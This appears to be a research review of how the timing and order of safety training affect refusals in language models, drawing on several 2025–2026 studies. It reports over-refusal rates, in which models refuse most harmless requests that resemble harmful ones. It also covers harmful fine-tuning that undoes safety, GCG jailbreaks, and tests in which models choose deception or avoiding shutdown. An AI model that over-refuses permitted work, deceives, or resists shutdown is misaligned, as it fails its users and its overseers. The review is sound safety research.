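Teaching safety first and knowledge second gave the most safety refusals, but the models also refused three quarters of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones and lost general ability. The reverse order kept general ability and most of the correct trivia answers, and halved the wrong ones. The order had the same kind of effect in all three models, although Qwen's trivia scores differed by less than 4 points between the two orders.

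Son and colleagues suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses answers in general before knowledge training can make the refusals selective. Their own single-phase runs are evidence against this for two of the models. After safety training alone, Llama refused 12.4% of the look-alikes and Qwen 20.4%, in both cases fewer than before. Adding the knowledge phase raised these rates to 74.8% and 65.8%. The over-refusal therefore came from the second phase. (Gemma is less clear, since it refused about 80% of look-alikes both before and after safety training.)

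Recency is a simpler explanation. The safety dataset is designed to reduce over-refusal, so a model trained on it last has just practised answering harmless prompts that look harmful. A safety phase with only harmful prompts and refusals could have the opposite effect if it also came last. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that safety training should generally come last.

Recency explains the results for general ability less well. Llama's score in school mathematics fell from 65.5% to 42.3% after knowledge training alone and to 50.3% after safety training alone, but it was 66.6% after knowledge training followed by safety training. It is unclear why two phases would do less damage than either one alone. The published figures include no measure of variation between runs, so chance may have contributed.

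The shuffled runs used the same data as the two-phase runs and came within about 3 points of knowledge-then-safety on both safety measures. But their share of correct trivia answers was 16 points lower, so here two separate phases worked better than a mixture. The learning rate may be part of the reason, because it rose briefly and then fell in each run, and a two-phase model probably went through that schedule twice.

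The absolute refusal rates on AdvBench may also be wrong, because the original Llama refused only 21% of AdvBench's harmful requests but 100% of XSTest's, although both sets are plain requests. The differences between the orders are large enough to remain despite some measurement error.

The two kinds of refusal affect each other because the model represents them similarly. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, with one for each kind of refusal and a harmless version of each. They measured how the model's activations shifted between each refused prompt and its harmless version. The average shifts for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar.

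The overlap was uneven. A simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals from the activations also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The single-phase runs roughly fit this pattern. Safety training alone raised refusals of trivia questions by 15 to 30 points, while knowledge training alone raised refusals on AdvBench by 10 to 13 points.

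### Harmful training before safety training

*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's safety depends only on its last training phase. The study used two copies each of Qwen 1.5 models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. One copy trained on safe responses to 1,000 prompts. The other first trained on harmful responses to those prompts, then went through the same safety training.

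The two copies looked equally safe afterwards, with harmful response rates below 0.5% on 320 plain requests. The researchers then trained both on harmful examples again and measured how quickly their safety came undone. These are the harmful response rates, averaged over three runs:

| Later harmful examples | 0.5B: safety only | 0.5B: harmful first | 4B: safety only | 4B: harmful first | 7B: safety only | 7B: harmful first |
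|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 200 | 18.5% | 25.4% | 32.9% | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.3% |
| 600 | 25.0% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 44.4% | 48.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 | 26.7% | 29.6% | 40.7% | 41.0% | 45.8% | 51.5% |

Models with earlier harmful training lost safety faster. The difference was clearest in the 4-billion-parameter model after 200 examples, where the gap was 12 points and the standard deviations were below 3. That gap had closed by 800 examples, so the earlier training affected how quickly this model lost safety more than how much it lost. For the largest model, the gap was 3 to 6 points throughout, but the standard deviations at 200 examples were 7 to 8 points.

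Yang and colleagues also used a probe that translates a model's internal activations into words. While the models were refusing, the probe found slightly more words for harmful goals and methods in the copies with a harmful history. The difference was largest in the 4-billion-parameter model, at about 0.1 extra words in a list of 20.

The design leaves other explanations open. The later harmful examples appear to come from the same 1,000 pairs as the first harmful phase, so a model previously trained on harmful data may have been relearning particular answers. A new set of harmful examples would test whether it is more fragile in general. That model had also trained for longer, and it was not compared with a model trained on harmless data in the first phase.

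The safety phase also made only about 16 updates, with batches of 64 examples, while the harmful phase made 250, with batches of 4 and the same learning rate. The experiment therefore shows that a short safety phase can hide earlier harmful training, but not how much of that training's effect would remain after a long one.

### Learning one task before another

*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, in which refusal spread less after an imbalanced curriculum, uses toy networks to suggest a possible mechanism for such lasting effects. The networks in the main experiment have only two layers. Each network sees four strings of five symbols, each followed by its first or its last symbol. From these examples, it has to work out whether to give the first or the last symbol of a fifth string.

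In the balanced curriculum, half the examples followed each rule throughout. The imbalanced curriculum started with 90% of one rule and moved gradually to an even mixture. The researchers then trained the networks to refuse one task, with 10% of the examples still coming from the other. The balanced networks' needless refusals came early in fine-tuning and later faded.

To learn why the two curricula had different effects, the researchers replaced the output of the second layer's attention component with its average. In balanced networks, accuracy fell to 52% on one task and 43% on the other, so both tasks depended on that component. In imbalanced networks, accuracy fell to 2% on one task but stayed at 99% on the other. Because the imbalanced networks learned the tasks at different times, they developed partly separate circuits for them, so refusal training could change one and leave the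 other mostly unchanged.

Which task came first made no difference. A fixed mixture of 15% and 85% also reduced over-refusal. The benefit therefore seems to come from learning one task before the other, which an uneven mixture can cause without a schedule.

The results of a second experiment did depend on direction. Four-layer networks learned an invented language with rules such as "anyone named Bob must be a builder". The share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% during pretraining, stayed at 40%, or fell from 80% to 5%. All three schedules contained the same total amount of rule-breaking text. Every network then trained only on sentences that followed the rules.

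After this fine-tuning, all the networks wrote almost no rule-breaking sentences of their own, but they differed when a prompt directly triggered a rule. Networks that had started with mostly rule-following text broke the rules about as rarely as networks trained on 5% rule-breaking text throughout. Networks trained in the reverse order did as badly as those trained on 80% rule-breaking text throughout. If the most recent pretraining text mattered most, the reverse order should have done better, because it ended with mostly rule-following text. The text learned first mattered more, at least in a tiny model trained on the same 1,200 sentences hundreds of times.

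### When safety data enters pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when safety data was introduced in pretraining a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. The safety data consists of harmful web text rewritten to explain why the content is dangerous, and conversations in which the model refuses. They added it at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until they added it, the model trained only on text rated as safe.

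In one version of the experiment, the data also included a special tag that marks harmful text. This allows a safer way of generating answers, which develops ten candidates in parallel and repeatedly drops the half most likely to be followed by the tag.

All the models then received the same chat training, which included safety examples. To see whether safety survived harmless fine-tuning, Sam and colleagues finally trained them for one pass on school mathematics. The best starting point depended on the test and on how the model generated its answers:

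| Test | Ordinary generation | Generation using the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests after chat training | Safest when started at 20% or 60% | Safest when started at 0% |
| Harmful requests after mathematics training | Safest when started at about 20% | Safest when started at 0% |
| Jailbreaks with an optimized string (GCG) | Little difference | Most robust when started at 20% or 60% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | Slightly fewer refusals with an early start | Slightly more refusals with an early start |

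Before chat training, the model that never saw the safety data was the least safe under ordinary generation, so leaving out harmful material was less effective than explaining it. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that a short delay lets the model form stable concepts before it learns which ones are dangerous, but that a tag works best when the model has seen it throughout training.

Starting the safety data early did not clearly reduce general ability. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the data started at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% without the safety data. The over-refusal results are less informative because they come from everyday instructions rather than harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

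Timing and quantity change together in this design. A model that starts at 0% trains on the safety mixture for 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. This result rules out the explanation that more is always better, but a moderate amount could still be best regardless of when the model sees it. A run that spread the safety data of the 60% start evenly over all of pretraining would separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Each condition also appears to have only one pretrained model, so the error bands reflect repeated sampling of answers and not differences between training runs.

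Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found that a very late start can work too. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. In the test, the model chose between two actions, one of which might involve deception or avoiding shutdown. The share of bad choices fell from 45% to 9%. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base training gave most of this benefit.

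The test does not measure refusals, so the result may not carry over to harmful requests. The last 10% was also a separate phase with higher-quality data and a renewed learning rate, which could make late documents more effective than their position alone would. A late start lets developers improve an existing base model without pretraining it again.

The benefit persisted through later phases. After identical supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with the added documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Documents about misbehaving AI systems raised bad choices from 45% to 51% in the base model, but after fine-tuning, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one.

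This may be compatible with the *DANGERLENS* result that a harmful history made models more fragile, although the two seem to conflict. Tice and colleagues measured how the finished model behaved, while Yang and colleagues measured how quickly further training could undo its safety. The effects of bad early data could be easy to train away and still leave the model's safety easier to undo later.

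### What developers disclose

Developers of open models publish the most about their training phases. *Olmo 3* uses safety data in at least the first two of its three phases, which are supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Tice and colleagues, who reused the data, count 150,000 safety examples among the 2.15 million supervised conversations (about 7%) and 26,000 among the 270,000 preference pairs (about 10%).

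Latif and colleagues measured the released 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of harmful requests. One branch of the model family answers directly, and the other writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the rates of harmful responses, judged on the final answers.

| | Direct: SORRY-Bench | Direct: AILuminate | Reasoning: SORRY-Bench | Reasoning: AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 35.4% |
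| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| After all three phases | 3.9% | 9.8% | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first phase. The later phases roughly doubled the direct model's rate on AILuminate and changed the other rates by less than 2 points. A developer who tested safety only after the first phase would have overestimated the direct model's safety.

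The family also includes models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Their harmful response rates on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after training on general tasks, which is higher than the base model's rate. Without the supervised phase, safety depended heavily on what the reinforcement learning rewarded. These models differ in their data and objectives as well as their phases, so comparing them doesn't show which order is best.

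*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the same three phases for the previous generation. Its comparison of DPO learning rates uses an average score that excludes safety. The learning rate affects how much DPO, the second phase, can change what the model learned in the first, so choosing a rate by that average could weaken refusals without anyone noticing.

*SafeWork-R1* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) makes the most explicit argument for a particular order. It describes a 72-billion-parameter model that reads images and text. After supervised training on long chains of reasoning, the model goes through two stages of reinforcement learning. The first covers only general ability, and the second combines it with safety and values. The next phase, which trains the model to reason more briefly, also includes safety data.

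The developers give two reasons for this order. They observed that models tend to forget safety when they later train on complex reasoning tasks. They also argue that a more capable model understands instructions better, so it can recognize risks in complicated requests. The finished model improved on its starting point by an average of 46.5% on safety benchmarks and 13.5% on general ones, which shows that the whole pipeline worked. But *SafeWork-R1* does not test the order with a run that reverses the two stages. The second stage is also not purely a safety phase, because it keeps general tasks in the mixture.

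Putting supervised training before reinforcement learning has better support, since SaFeR-Steer worked poorly without its supervised stage and TARS also begins with one. However, this evidence is about the order of training methods and doesn't establish which phase should include the safety data.

For most other chat models, outsiders cannot tell when safety training happens. Son and colleagues trained their own versions of standard models because the pipelines that teach those models to refuse are, they write, often undisclosed. No developer appears to have published a comparison of the same safety data in different post-training phases, but others could run one on open models. Starting from Olmo's supervised model, a researcher could run DPO once with the 26,000 safety pairs and once without them, then add the pairs to the second run in a short final phase.
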